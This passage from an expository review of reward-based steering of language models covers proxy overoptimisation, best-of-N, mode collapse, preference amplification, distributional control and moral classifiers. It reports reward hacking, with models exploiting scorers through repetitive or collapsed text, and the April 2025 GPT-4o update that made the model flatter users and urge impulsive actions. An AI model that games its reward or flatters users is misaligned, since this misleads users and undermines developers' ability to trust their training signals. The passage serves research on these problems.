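| Threshold t | Probability moved above t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
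|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the reward has a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same extra reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the base model, so no choice of β prevents this. If the extreme scores are errors, readers get essentially the base model's text. A finite set of texts always has a highest reward, so the theorem applies to language models only approximately, and only when scores follow a heavy-tailed curve up to very large values. Capping the reward prevents the problem.

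Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are also independent of quality. Then exp[(quality + error)/β] splits into exp(quality/β) · exp(error/β), and tilting affects quality exactly as it would with a perfect reward. But independence is a strong condition. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality but makes large errors only on middling texts. The highest scores then go to overrated middling texts, so selecting for high scores does not improve quality.

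Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B, gave scores that roughly followed a bell curve on 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. A direct search for strings with extreme scores found nothing dangerous. Using the best string 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the original model but raise the reward by only about 0.02. Heavy tails therefore do not readily explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that errors and low quality tend to occur together.

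Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a text's probability more severely. They made a proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against it. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with a Rényi penalty. All these runs used the same penalty weight (β = 1), and the Rényi divergences in the experiment are never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty overall.

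Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, best-of-N avoids the catastrophic version of the problem because its expected proxy reward grows only as a power of log N, though ordinary overoptimisation remains possible.

### The dispute over best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the proxy has a small mean squared error, ε², on texts from the base model. Best-of-N makes no text more than N times as likely, so the mean squared error on the texts it returns is at most N·ε². For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, its shortfall in expected true reward against a good comparison policy is at most

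C/N + √N · ε,

where C measures how much more likely the comparison policy makes its texts than the base model does. Drawing more samples makes it likelier that a good text is among them, and likelier that an overrated one is too. With C = 1 and ε = 0.001, the best choice is N ≈ 160, which gives a shortfall of about 0.02. The best possible method achieves about 0.001. Huang and colleagues prove that this gap is real, since for every N there is a case in which best-of-N does no better than about ε^(2/3).

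Their alternative, a *pessimistic* variant, limits how much a high score can raise the probability of a rare text. It replaces the multiplier exp(r/β) with (r − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative, and chooses λ so that the probabilities sum to one. In the neighbour's plants example at β = 0.5, λ is almost exactly 0. The replies with rewards 0, 1 and 2 get probabilities of 0, 0.60 and 0.40. The rare sermon, with a reward of 10, gets a probability of 1 in 50,000, compared with 98 per cent under the exponential multiplier. In this method β controls how cautious the sampling is and N affects only its accuracy, so performance never drops below a guaranteed level as N grows.

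In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Ved Sriraman and Adam Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N than the earlier paper, which Block co-authored. They measure success by win-rate, the chance that the chosen text is truly better than a fresh one from the base model, counting a tie as half a win. They measure the proxy's error by how often it misjudges which of two base-model texts is better. Under these definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

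The two results are compatible because one concerns expected reward and the other concerns win-rate, and rare, severe mistakes affect these measures differently. If a method returns a disastrous text, with a true reward of −100, once in every 100 replies, this lowers the expected reward by about 1 but the win-rate by at most 0.01. The proof against best-of-N relies on rare texts that have a large effect on expected reward but barely change the win-rate. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant, and Huang and colleagues also find best-of-N close to optimal. For moral or medical advice, where one terrible reply can outweigh many small improvements, expected reward seems the better goal, provided that the sizes of the rewards reflect how much better or worse one reply is than another.

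According to both papers, best-of-N overoptimises when N is too large. As a simpler safeguard than the pessimistic variant, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N texts and returning a random one from the top N/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, the program picks at random among the best 50. Increasing N with M fixed makes the cut-off more accurate without making the selection more extreme. They prove that this method's win-rate is close to optimal and that the pessimistic variant's can be far worse.

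### What helped in experiments

Huang and colleagues tested their variant with the language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model on school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and harder mathematics (MATH).

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
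|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points elsewhere, so many of the differences could be chance. The pessimistic variant helped most clearly with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N made the answers worse than no steering. The comparison also favours the pessimistic variant, because Huang and colleagues tuned its β but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Using a better reward model made a much larger difference than using a more cautious method.

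*Best-of-Tails (2026)* suggests that the right amount of caution varies from prompt to prompt, depending on how many responses crowd near the proxy's maximum score. (It calls a crowded top a "heavy tail", which is a different use of the term from the one above.)

Another approach is to combine several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, show that shared errors limit the benefit. In their simplified model of yes-or-no questions, ten scorers that are each right 84 per cent of the time would together be right 99.9 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, they reach only 91 per cent, and adding more scorers cannot raise this above 92 per cent. Reward models trained on similar data probably share many errors. Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors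 (2023) likewise found that combining reward models reduces overoptimisation but does not eliminate it.

Wang and colleagues therefore fit the weight of each model on a small sample of answers with known true rewards, extending an earlier method called HedgeTune. A weight can become negative if a model tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones. They report better robustness on visual questions and mathematics, where true rewards for calibration are easy to obtain. Questions of taste or morals have no answer key, so the calibration would again depend on somebody's judgment.

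Retraining the proxy on fresh judgments should also help. If developers do this at k evenly spaced points during reinforcement learning, the curve fitted by Gao and colleagues predicts an extra gain of b · d · log k. They did not test this extrapolation, which assumes that a and b stay the same after each retraining.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

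The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's earlier and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

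OpenAI has not published the weights, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose the main reward is 1.0 lower for a flattering reply than for a frank one, while the thumbs signal is 0.8 higher. With weights of 0.7 on the main reward and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, the frank reply scores 0.46 higher overall. Changing the weights to 0.4 and 0.6 puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.08, so training then favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

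OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem, and none of them tested for sycophancy. Trials with a small number of users went well, but OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they share much of the bias of the reward they are supposed to check. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trials liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over behaviour problems even when the user trials looked good.

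The case shows the same kind of error as the experiments of Gao and colleagues, but in a product that, by OpenAI's count, 500 million people used each week. It differs from those experiments because OpenAI changed the reward itself and did not publish a curve comparing the proxy reward with true quality.

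## How precisely steering controls the text

Even with an accurate reward, steering rarely changes only the quality it aims at. Its precision also depends on whether the target concerns single texts or the mix of texts a model produces. A reward scores one text at a time, so it suits a target such as making every review favourable, which can be checked one review at a time. It is much less suited to making half of all biographies about women, because no single biography can satisfy or violate that target.

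### Sentiment, toxicity and instructions

The sentiment experiments of Ziegler and colleagues showed that changing one attribute of a text is fairly easy, but it is harder to do this without changing anything else. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, steered GPT-2 toward 17 targets, including single words such as "Paris", lists of topic words and the labels of four classifiers. For the label "very positive", they first trained the model on the classifier's output alone. One resulting text began "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance", and the classifier labeled it "very positive".

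Adding the KL penalty of Ziegler and colleagues restored the grammar. But among 10,000 samples, the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" appeared 4,418 times, and one other sentence appeared 3,560 times. Each copy is fluent and satisfies the classifier, so the problem is visible only to someone who reads many samples.

Instructions are a more varied target than sentiment, because they differ from one conversation to the next. In *SyRuP*, Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) steered models toward system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model about its role, style and limits. They trained a small network to score each candidate token by how well it fits the system prompt. During generation, their method adds this score to the model's own score for the token, along with a term for how much the system prompt raises or lowers the model's score.

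GPT-4o mini graded the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 3.25 to 3.95 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 3.81 to 4.23 for one with 3 billion, and from 3.91 to 4.32 for one with 8 billion. ARGS, an older decoding method, raised the largest model's average only to 4.00 and lowered the smallest model's to 3.19. The improvement was less clear on IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. The method only matched the strongest alternatives there, though Kim and colleagues had not retrained it for that test. No people graded the answers, so some of the gain on the first benchmark may reflect GPT-4o mini's grading biases.

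Toxicity is a simpler target because one classifier can serve every prompt. Often the text only has to meet a minimum standard, so a filter like the one from Einbinder and colleagues works well. A reward that keeps rising with the classifier's confidence encourages the same repetition as the "very positive" label.

### Letting the user set the balance

Two desirable qualities often pull against each other, and users may want different compromises. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, let the user choose the compromise while a model describes a picture. One reward model favours captions that mention nothing absent from the picture, and another favours captions that mention more of what is there. The program generates 30 candidates for the next sentence and keeps the one with the highest value of

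w · (accuracy reward) + (1 − w) · (coverage reward),

where the user sets w between 0 and 1. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, on photographs from the COCO dataset.

| Setting | Mentioned objects that are not in the picture | Objects in the picture that the caption mentions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.1% | 81.3% |
| w = 1 | 4.5% | 76.0% |
| w = 0.75 | 4.8% | 76.8% |
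| w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% |
| w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% |
| w = 0 | 24.2% | 85.2% |

Changing w does steer the captions, and at w = 0.25 they cover as much as unsteered ones with about half the errors. These figures come from benchmark measures, not from the two reward models, so the gains are not just higher reward scores. But the control is uneven, since lowering w from 1 to 0.25 adds about 3 percentage points of error and lowering it from 0.25 to 0 adds more than 16. As with rubric criteria, equal weights do not guarantee equal influence. Captions were also about 14 per cent longer at w = 0 than at w = 1, which is unsurprising when one of the rewards counts objects.

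### A story scorer trained on critiques

Many literary qualities have no ready-made classifier. In *Cut the CARP*, an early project, Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) took the reward from readers' written comments on stories. They collected about 1.38 million critiques of passages from more than 80,000 unpublished stories and trained two networks, one to turn a passage into a list of numbers and one to do the same for a critique. Training made each passage's numbers more similar to those of its own critique and less similar to those of the other critiques in a batch of 2,048. To rule out shortcuts, they removed names and masked any run of four or more words that a critique quoted from the passage.

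The resulting scorer, CARP, measures how well a comment fits a passage, not how good the passage is, so "This kind of drags on" can score highly. Matiana and colleagues asked 200 people to choose among nine comments for each of seven stories, then compared the distribution of their choices with CARP's. The cosine similarity reached 0.9 in some cases, but this is limited evidence of agreement because even unrelated distributions have a fairly high cosine when every comment has a positive share in both. Larger versions of CARP did agree better with the readers.

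Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) used this scorer as a reward in *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained a 750-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on simple five-sentence stories about everyday events. Then they used PPO to raise CARP's similarity score between each continuation and a chosen criterion, with a penalty at each token for drifting from the original model. The model received the first five tokens of a story and wrote up to 60 more. They trained only its last two layers, and a run took about an hour on one GPU.

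This first version was unreliable. CARP gave most continuations similar, middling scores, so PPO had only a weak training signal. The model learned nothing for some criteria, and for others it produced text that exploited the scorer, and its output collapsed.

Castricato and colleagues fixed this by replacing the open-ended score with a choice among a few labels. They grouped the critiques by similarity, which gave 91 clusters and left half of the critiques unclustered. They read samples from each cluster, named the story feature it concerned, dropped the ambiguous clusters and merged duplicates. For the experiments they kept six well-separated topics: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting. They tuned the scorer on 1,000 examples of each topic so that it divides its probability among the six labels, and rewarded the model according to the probability of the desired label.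 To earn a high reward for "imagery", a passage now has to fit that label better than the other five, which spreads the rewards further apart. A second scorer, trained with machine-labelled stories, classified the main character as good, neutral or evil.

The study tested whether readers noticed the difference. Each of 25 people recruited online read 44 story segments and chose the label that best fitted each one. The table shows how often they chose the intended label.

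| Story generator | Topic (6 labels) | Character (3 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-2 with GeDi, which adjusts token scores using a second model | 37.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, given the criterion in its prompt | 48.9% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2 trained with the original scorer | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-2 trained with the repaired scorer | 61.5% | 67.5% |

The repaired system did best on every topic except religion. Castricato and colleagues say that people "preferred" it to GPT-NeoX-20B, a model more than 20 times its size. But readers identified what each story was about and were never asked which they liked, so the results are evidence of control, not quality. The study was also small, with about 1,100 judgments of some 720 segments. GPT-NeoX-20B was not trained to follow instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models, which follow such requests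 far better.

Steering toward a target also changed other features of the text. The model had trained on plain stories, but under the new reward it wrote in a more elaborate style, closer to that of the stories used to build the scorer. One segment written for "imagery" describes a creature "putrefying everything around it to a damnable criseness", which is vivid but includes a made-up word. Stories with good characters tended to be about family, and stories with bad ones tended to involve accidents. In preliminary experiments the system often confused extreme violence with humour. These associations probably came from the scorer's data, and a reader who asked only for a good character or a funny scene would get them too.

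### How a small majority becomes near-unanimity

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the base model writes the two equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. The reward-tilted distribution multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.41/β), which equals 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model gives A 60 per cent of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98 per cent of the time.

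| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive this rule in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The problems described in the previous section are absent here, since the reward is accurate and training has reached the exact optimum. Even β = 1 preserves the raters' split only because the base model gave the options equal probability.

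Whether this amplification is a fault depends on why people disagree. If 40 per cent of the raters made a mistake, overriding them improves the answers. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37 per cent of the comparisons in one widely used dataset and that much of this is probably noise. But if the raters disagree about how to reduce inequality, amplification removes a view that many of them hold.

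The narrowing also affects choices nobody has a strong view about. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, it often named the doctor Amelia. The usual remedy is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely at every step. At a temperature of 1.4, the names varied, but one story ended in fragments of computer code.

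Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, separates two effects of the KL penalty, which favours both varied output and texts that are likely under the base model. It gives variety its own weight, α, and keeps β for the other effect. The optimum is then proportional to π₀(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α). If the base model assigns the options equal probability and α = 1, A gets 60 per cent again, whatever the value of β. In practice, they found that an intermediate α worked best, because quality fell when α was high. Quality may fall because, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula raises the base model's probabilities to the power 0.1, which removes most of the difference in probability between fluent and garbled text.

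### Why the optimum itself can be narrow

*Mode collapse* is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few high-reward texts. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, prove that under common settings the penalised objective has such a policy as its optimum. More data, more computation or better optimisation therefore cannot prevent the collapse. The proof compares two texts under the reward-tilted distribution p, where the constant Z cancels:

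log[ p(y₁) / p(y₂) ] = log[ π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ] + [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] / β.

If the base model finds two texts equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the text with the higher reward becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the second term is zero and the ratio stays as it was in the base model, whatever the value of β. A mathematics reward gives every correct solution the same score, so a correct solution that the base model writes a fifteenth as often as another will still be a fifteenth as likely after ideal training.

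When both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, β determines which text is more likely. In one example, an answer with a reward of 0.75 is about 6.7 times as likely under the base model as an answer with a reward of 1. At β = 0.15, the lower-reward answer is still slightly more likely at the optimum. The higher-reward answer is 1.8 times as likely as the other at β = 0.10, and about ten billion times as likely at β = 0.01. The two are equally likely only near β = 0.13, and no single β can balance many good answers at once.

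GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method sets a threshold for what counts as a good text and uses the most likely good text, z, as an anchor. Every good text y receives the reward r(z) + β · log[π₀(z)/π₀(y)], which exactly compensates for its being rarer than the anchor. In the example of the neighbour's plants, suppose both replies that advise telling her count as good. At β = 0.1, the ordinary optimum gives the longer one over 99.9 per cent of the probability, while the changed rewards give each about half. However, the method ignores any difference in quality above the threshold. GX-Chen and colleagues report higher quality and more variety in experiments with language models and with models that design molecules.

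*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) and Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, instead blame the loss of variety on the direction of the divergence used in training. Training moves the policy π toward the target p by reducing the reverse divergence, KL(π‖p). This averages over the policy's own texts, so it only lightly penalises omitting a good text. The forward divergence, KL(p‖π), averages over the target's texts and penalises omissions heavily. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction matters mainly when a model is too limited to match the target. A flexible model reaches the same distribution with either divergence, so its texts will lack variety if the target is narrow.

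Real networks may well be limited in this way. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for valid texts and 0 for the rest. The ideal policy keeps all the valid texts in their original proportions, but a network may be unable to represent it. When β is small, training must still make nearly every output valid, and the network may be able to do so only by repeating a few safe answers.

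Another cause is the path that training takes. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) point out that policy gradients reinforce good but rare texts slowly, so equally good common ones pull further and further ahead. Suppose a policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.7. If exact gradient steps raise the expected reward with no penalty, then by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 0.01, the more common correct answer leads the other by about 14 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. With a KL penalty, the optimum would restore the 2-to-1 ratio, so the paper's claim that collapse is unavoidable regardless of the penalty is too strong. But some developers train with no effective penalty, as the medical-rubric experiments described earlier show.

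Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the batch. Without a penalty, training settles on a policy that gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward, so two equally good answers are equally likely. On a small two-dimensional test problem with several equally good outcomes, this reduced the distance to the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The method requires a program that recognises when two outputs count as the same outcome, which is easy for a final number and hard for an essay.

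Training can also reward variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to answer under several numbered roles and rewards each answer for differing from the most similar other answer. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. Only answers above a quality threshold earn the variety reward. The method also needs penalties for long answers and for switching language, which would otherwise be easy ways to look different.

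### Losing the ability to take the other side

A narrow default does little harm if users can easily ask for something else. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users still can after a model is trained to favor one of two opposing values. They used questions about everyday decisions in which the two possible actions express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such pairs, they trained one copy of a model toward each value, using GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4.

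Models trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers, chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This happened even when the original model had leaned the other way, and it also happened on topics absent from training and in answers the models wrote in their own words. As training continued, the models also stopped following instructions to answer from the opposing side. RLHF and DPO had the same two effects, and weaker KL penalties made the models even less able to follow those instructions.

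Dierking and colleagues then asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given value. The models increasingly failed at this too. Most failures to follow an instruction occurred on questions where the model could not identify the matching answer, and only a small share looked like refusals. Brief further training on identification alone raised Llama 3.1's ability both to identify the matching answer and to follow the instruction from near zero to over 90 per cent, while the model largely kept its default. The prompts for the two tasks are worded similarly, so some of this recovery may be transfer from one to the other.

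The experiment shows that a reward can change what a model is able to express on request, as well as what it says by default. It does not measure how steerable deployed models are, because its training signal was deliberately one-sided and commercial developers combine many objectives.

### Outputs that are too varied

Models can also err in the other direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. In a population that splits 60 to 40 between two answers, this chance is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. For a model that splits 98 to 2, it is 0.96. Dividing the model's chance by the population's gives about 1.8. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

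Of four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, three had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on three social surveys. On programming problems, where the measure was structural similarity between programs, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did. Fine-tuning on more human answers moved the ratios closer to 1, from both above and below. But with too little data, fine-tuning itself can leave a model too uniform or too varied, and small models trained on artificial languages showed both errors.

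This does not contradict GX-Chen and colleagues. Fine-tuning on human answers trains the model toward the human distribution, so its errors shrink with more data. Maximising a reward usually trains the model toward a narrower distribution, and more data brings it closer to that. The measured effects of RLHF also vary by task. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Robert Kirk and co-authors in which RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference to it in instruction following.

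### Setting a target for the whole output

Khalifa and colleagues let the designer specify the mix directly. Their method, *distributional control*, takes features that a program can detect in a text and a desired average for each. An average of 1 for "is about sport" means that every text must be about sport, while an average of 0.5 for "is about a woman" means that half of the texts must be. Among all distributions with these averages, the method picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. If φ₁(y), φ₂(y) and so on are the features, that distribution is proportional to

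π₀(y) · exp( λ₁·φ₁(y) + λ₂·φ₂(y) + … ),

where the numbers λ are chosen to produce the desired averages. When a feature must hold for every text, its λ grows without limit, which amounts to discarding the texts that lack it.

The base model, a GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies, wrote about women 7.4 per cent of the time. To reach one half, the odds must rise from 0.074/0.926 to 1, a factor of 12.5, so λ is log(12.5), or about 2.53. Each biography of a woman becomes 12.5 times as likely relative to each biography of a man, and the proportions within each group stay the same. The divergence from the base model is only about 0.65 nats. This is a reward-tilted distribution with β = 1 and a reward of 2.53 for a biography of a woman. The reward needed to reach one half depends on the base model. If the model already wrote about women half of the time, the same reward would raise the share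 to 93 per cent.

In general, the method estimates λ from samples of the base model and then trains a policy to match the target. Each sampled text counts in proportion to its weight under the target divided by its probability under the model that produced it. A text that the sampling model produces too often therefore counts for less, a correction that ordinary reward training does not make. When the trained policy comes closer to the target than the sampling model is, the policy replaces it as the source of samples.

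| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 50% women | 7.4% | about 36% |
| 40% science | 1.5% | 20% |
| 40% art | about 10% | 32% |
| 10% business | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% sport | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| 100% science and 50% women | 1.2% and 7.4% | 75% and 29% |

A single run targeted all four professions in the middle rows. Every figure moved in the right direction, but the rare categories fell well short of their targets. The formula for the target distribution is exact, so the shortfall comes from estimating λ and mainly from training the policy to match that distribution. The counts also come from a classifier, so they include its errors.

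Later methods adapt the idea to current training. *MaD-RL* (2026) computes rewards from a known target distribution and from how often each outcome appears among the model's own samples. Dierking and colleagues combine a target mix of perspectives with an ordinary reward. They prove that the best compromise changes only how often each perspective appears and keeps the reward-optimal distribution of answers within each perspective. If reward training alone would give a 98-to-2 split and the target is 60 to 40, weighting the reward and the target equally gives about 90 to 10.

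In a preliminary test on Llama 3 8B, the method raised the reward for one pair of values and brought the mix for another pair closer to its target. To save samples, the method pools the answers to all relevant prompts before comparing them with the target. A model could therefore meet a half-and-half target by always taking the individualist side on questions about work and the collectivist side on those about family.

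## Experiments with moral content as the reward

Steering toward moral content requires a program that can score it. Researchers have used a classifier of acceptable behaviour, a rubric for moral reasoning and a model's own judgments of which of two arguments is better. Training raised the score in all these cases, but only some of the researchers checked anything else.

### A classifier trained on a children's comic

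*Goofus & Gallant* is an American comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so its text is already labelled. In 2019, Spencer Frazier and co-authors used it to train a classifier that labels a sentence "normative" if the behaviour it describes fits social expectations and "non-normative" if it does not. *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) used this classifier to steer GPT-2.

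They first trained copies of the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on three collections: science fiction plot summaries, plot outlines from a writers' manual called *Plotto*, and ROCstories, which are five-sentence stories about everyday life. Each copy then read a sentence from its collection and wrote the next one. The classifier gave the new sentence a label C, which was 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable, and the training loss was

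loss = L · [1 + ρ · b · (1 − C)].

Here L is the average word-prediction loss, ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and b shrinks a little with each round of training. If ρ · b is 1, an unacceptable sentence has twice its ordinary loss. The label is binary, so a rude remark and a murder raise the loss by the same factor. Peng and colleagues call this a policy-gradient method, but it rescales a prediction loss instead of using an advantage. They don't make clear which target words the loss uses for a sentence the model has just written, and the evidence that the method works comes from their experimental results.

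Crowd workers labelled the sentences, with at least three people judging each one and the majority deciding.

| Story collection | Non-normative according to people | Non-normative according to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ROCstories | 58% → 23% | 64% → 26% |
| *Plotto* | 73% → 53% | 81% → 59% |
| Science fiction | 27% → 18% | 35% → 16% |

The text stayed about as fluent as before, judging by how predictable its words were. But the first two tests used only about 50 sentences per model, so the 20-point fall on *Plotto* has a margin of error of about 19 points. The largest fall, on ROCstories, also had little to do with the comic, because the comic-trained classifier worked poorly on those stories and Peng and colleagues collected new labels and trained another classifier for them.

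On science fiction, the classifier recorded a fall of 19 points, while people recorded a fall of only 8. The classifier flagged more sentences than people did before training and fewer afterwards. One would expect this if the model had learned some of the classifier's errors along with its sound judgments.

### What "acceptable" meant

The comic reflects mainstream American ideas of how a child should behave, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of norms might give different results. They also distinguish breaking a norm from acting immorally. Someone who defies an unjust custom breaks a norm, so a reward for normative text would discourage a model from describing that defiance.

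The problem is worse for stories because they need villains. The sentence "He considers himself morally superior to his family because he is wealthy" counted as non-normative, but it describes a vice without recommending it and could easily open a story in which the man learns better. The classifier evaluates one sentence at a time, so it cannot distinguish a story that condemns a cruel act from one that celebrates it. It can also miss a sentence that is harmless alone but cruel in context.

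Neutral sentences counted as acceptable, so the model could lower its rate of violations by avoiding moral subjects. The experiment therefore shows that a reward can remove descriptions of bad conduct, but not that the text became morally better. Peng and colleagues compare their method to "teaching a language model to censor itself", and they note that a trivial change to the formula would punish normative text instead.

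A sentiment score would not have been a good substitute for a measure of normativity. In a sample of 600 sentences, half from the science fiction collection and half written by the model, sentiment and normativity labels agreed only 53 per cent of the time. They can differ when, for example, a character dislikes repaying a debt or enjoys stealing.

### Separate rewards for the task and the norm

A program can also keep the moral score separate from the task reward. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) applied the comic-trained classifier to agents that play text games. The game supplied the task reward, and the classifier scored a written description of each action.

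In one game the agent is a post office clerk who earns rewards for stamping forms. It can also help customers, but each time it does, it gives up the reward for one form. Two of the methods multiplied the task reward by the classifier's score, and the resulting agents almost never helped. This is expected, because helping earns no task reward, so the product is zero whatever the moral score.

A third method, policy shaping, left the task reward unchanged. Just before each choice, it multiplied the agent's preference for each available action by the classifier's score for that action. This agent helped far more often, but it earned only about 40 per cent of the highest task score observed. This tradeoff would not be visible if the two rewards were combined into a single score.

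Multiplying the rewards worked better in a game about a superhero who can stop a bank robbery by a short violent route or a longer peaceful one. Both routes end in a task reward, so the classifier's score could determine which one the agents chose. Agents trained with the multiplied rewards nearly always chose the peaceful route, while an agent with no moral score preferred the violent one. The policy-shaping agent favoured the peaceful route less consistently, because the classifier misjudged some descriptions of peaceful actions.

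Al Nahian and colleagues had asked 50 people to describe the actions in their own words, and tested three sets of these descriptions separately with one of the multiplying agents. The agent strongly preferred peaceful actions with two of the sets but mixed peaceful and violent ones with the third, although the actions and their consequences were the same in all three.

### A rubric for moral reasoning

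A rubric can reward the reasoning in an answer, whereas the comic-trained classifier only labels behaviour. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and co-authors, pairs each moral dilemma with criteria written by philosophers, usually 10 to 30. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, gives useful help and avoids harmful advice. One part covers practical dilemmas, and another tests reasoning within a named theory, such as utilitarianism (judging actions by their overall consequences) or deontology (judging them by duties and rules).

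In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using the rubric score as the reward. The small judge model described earlier gave the verdicts. It matched GPT-5 less often on the named theories (69 per cent) than on the practical dilemmas (87 per cent), so the reward was noisier for the theories.

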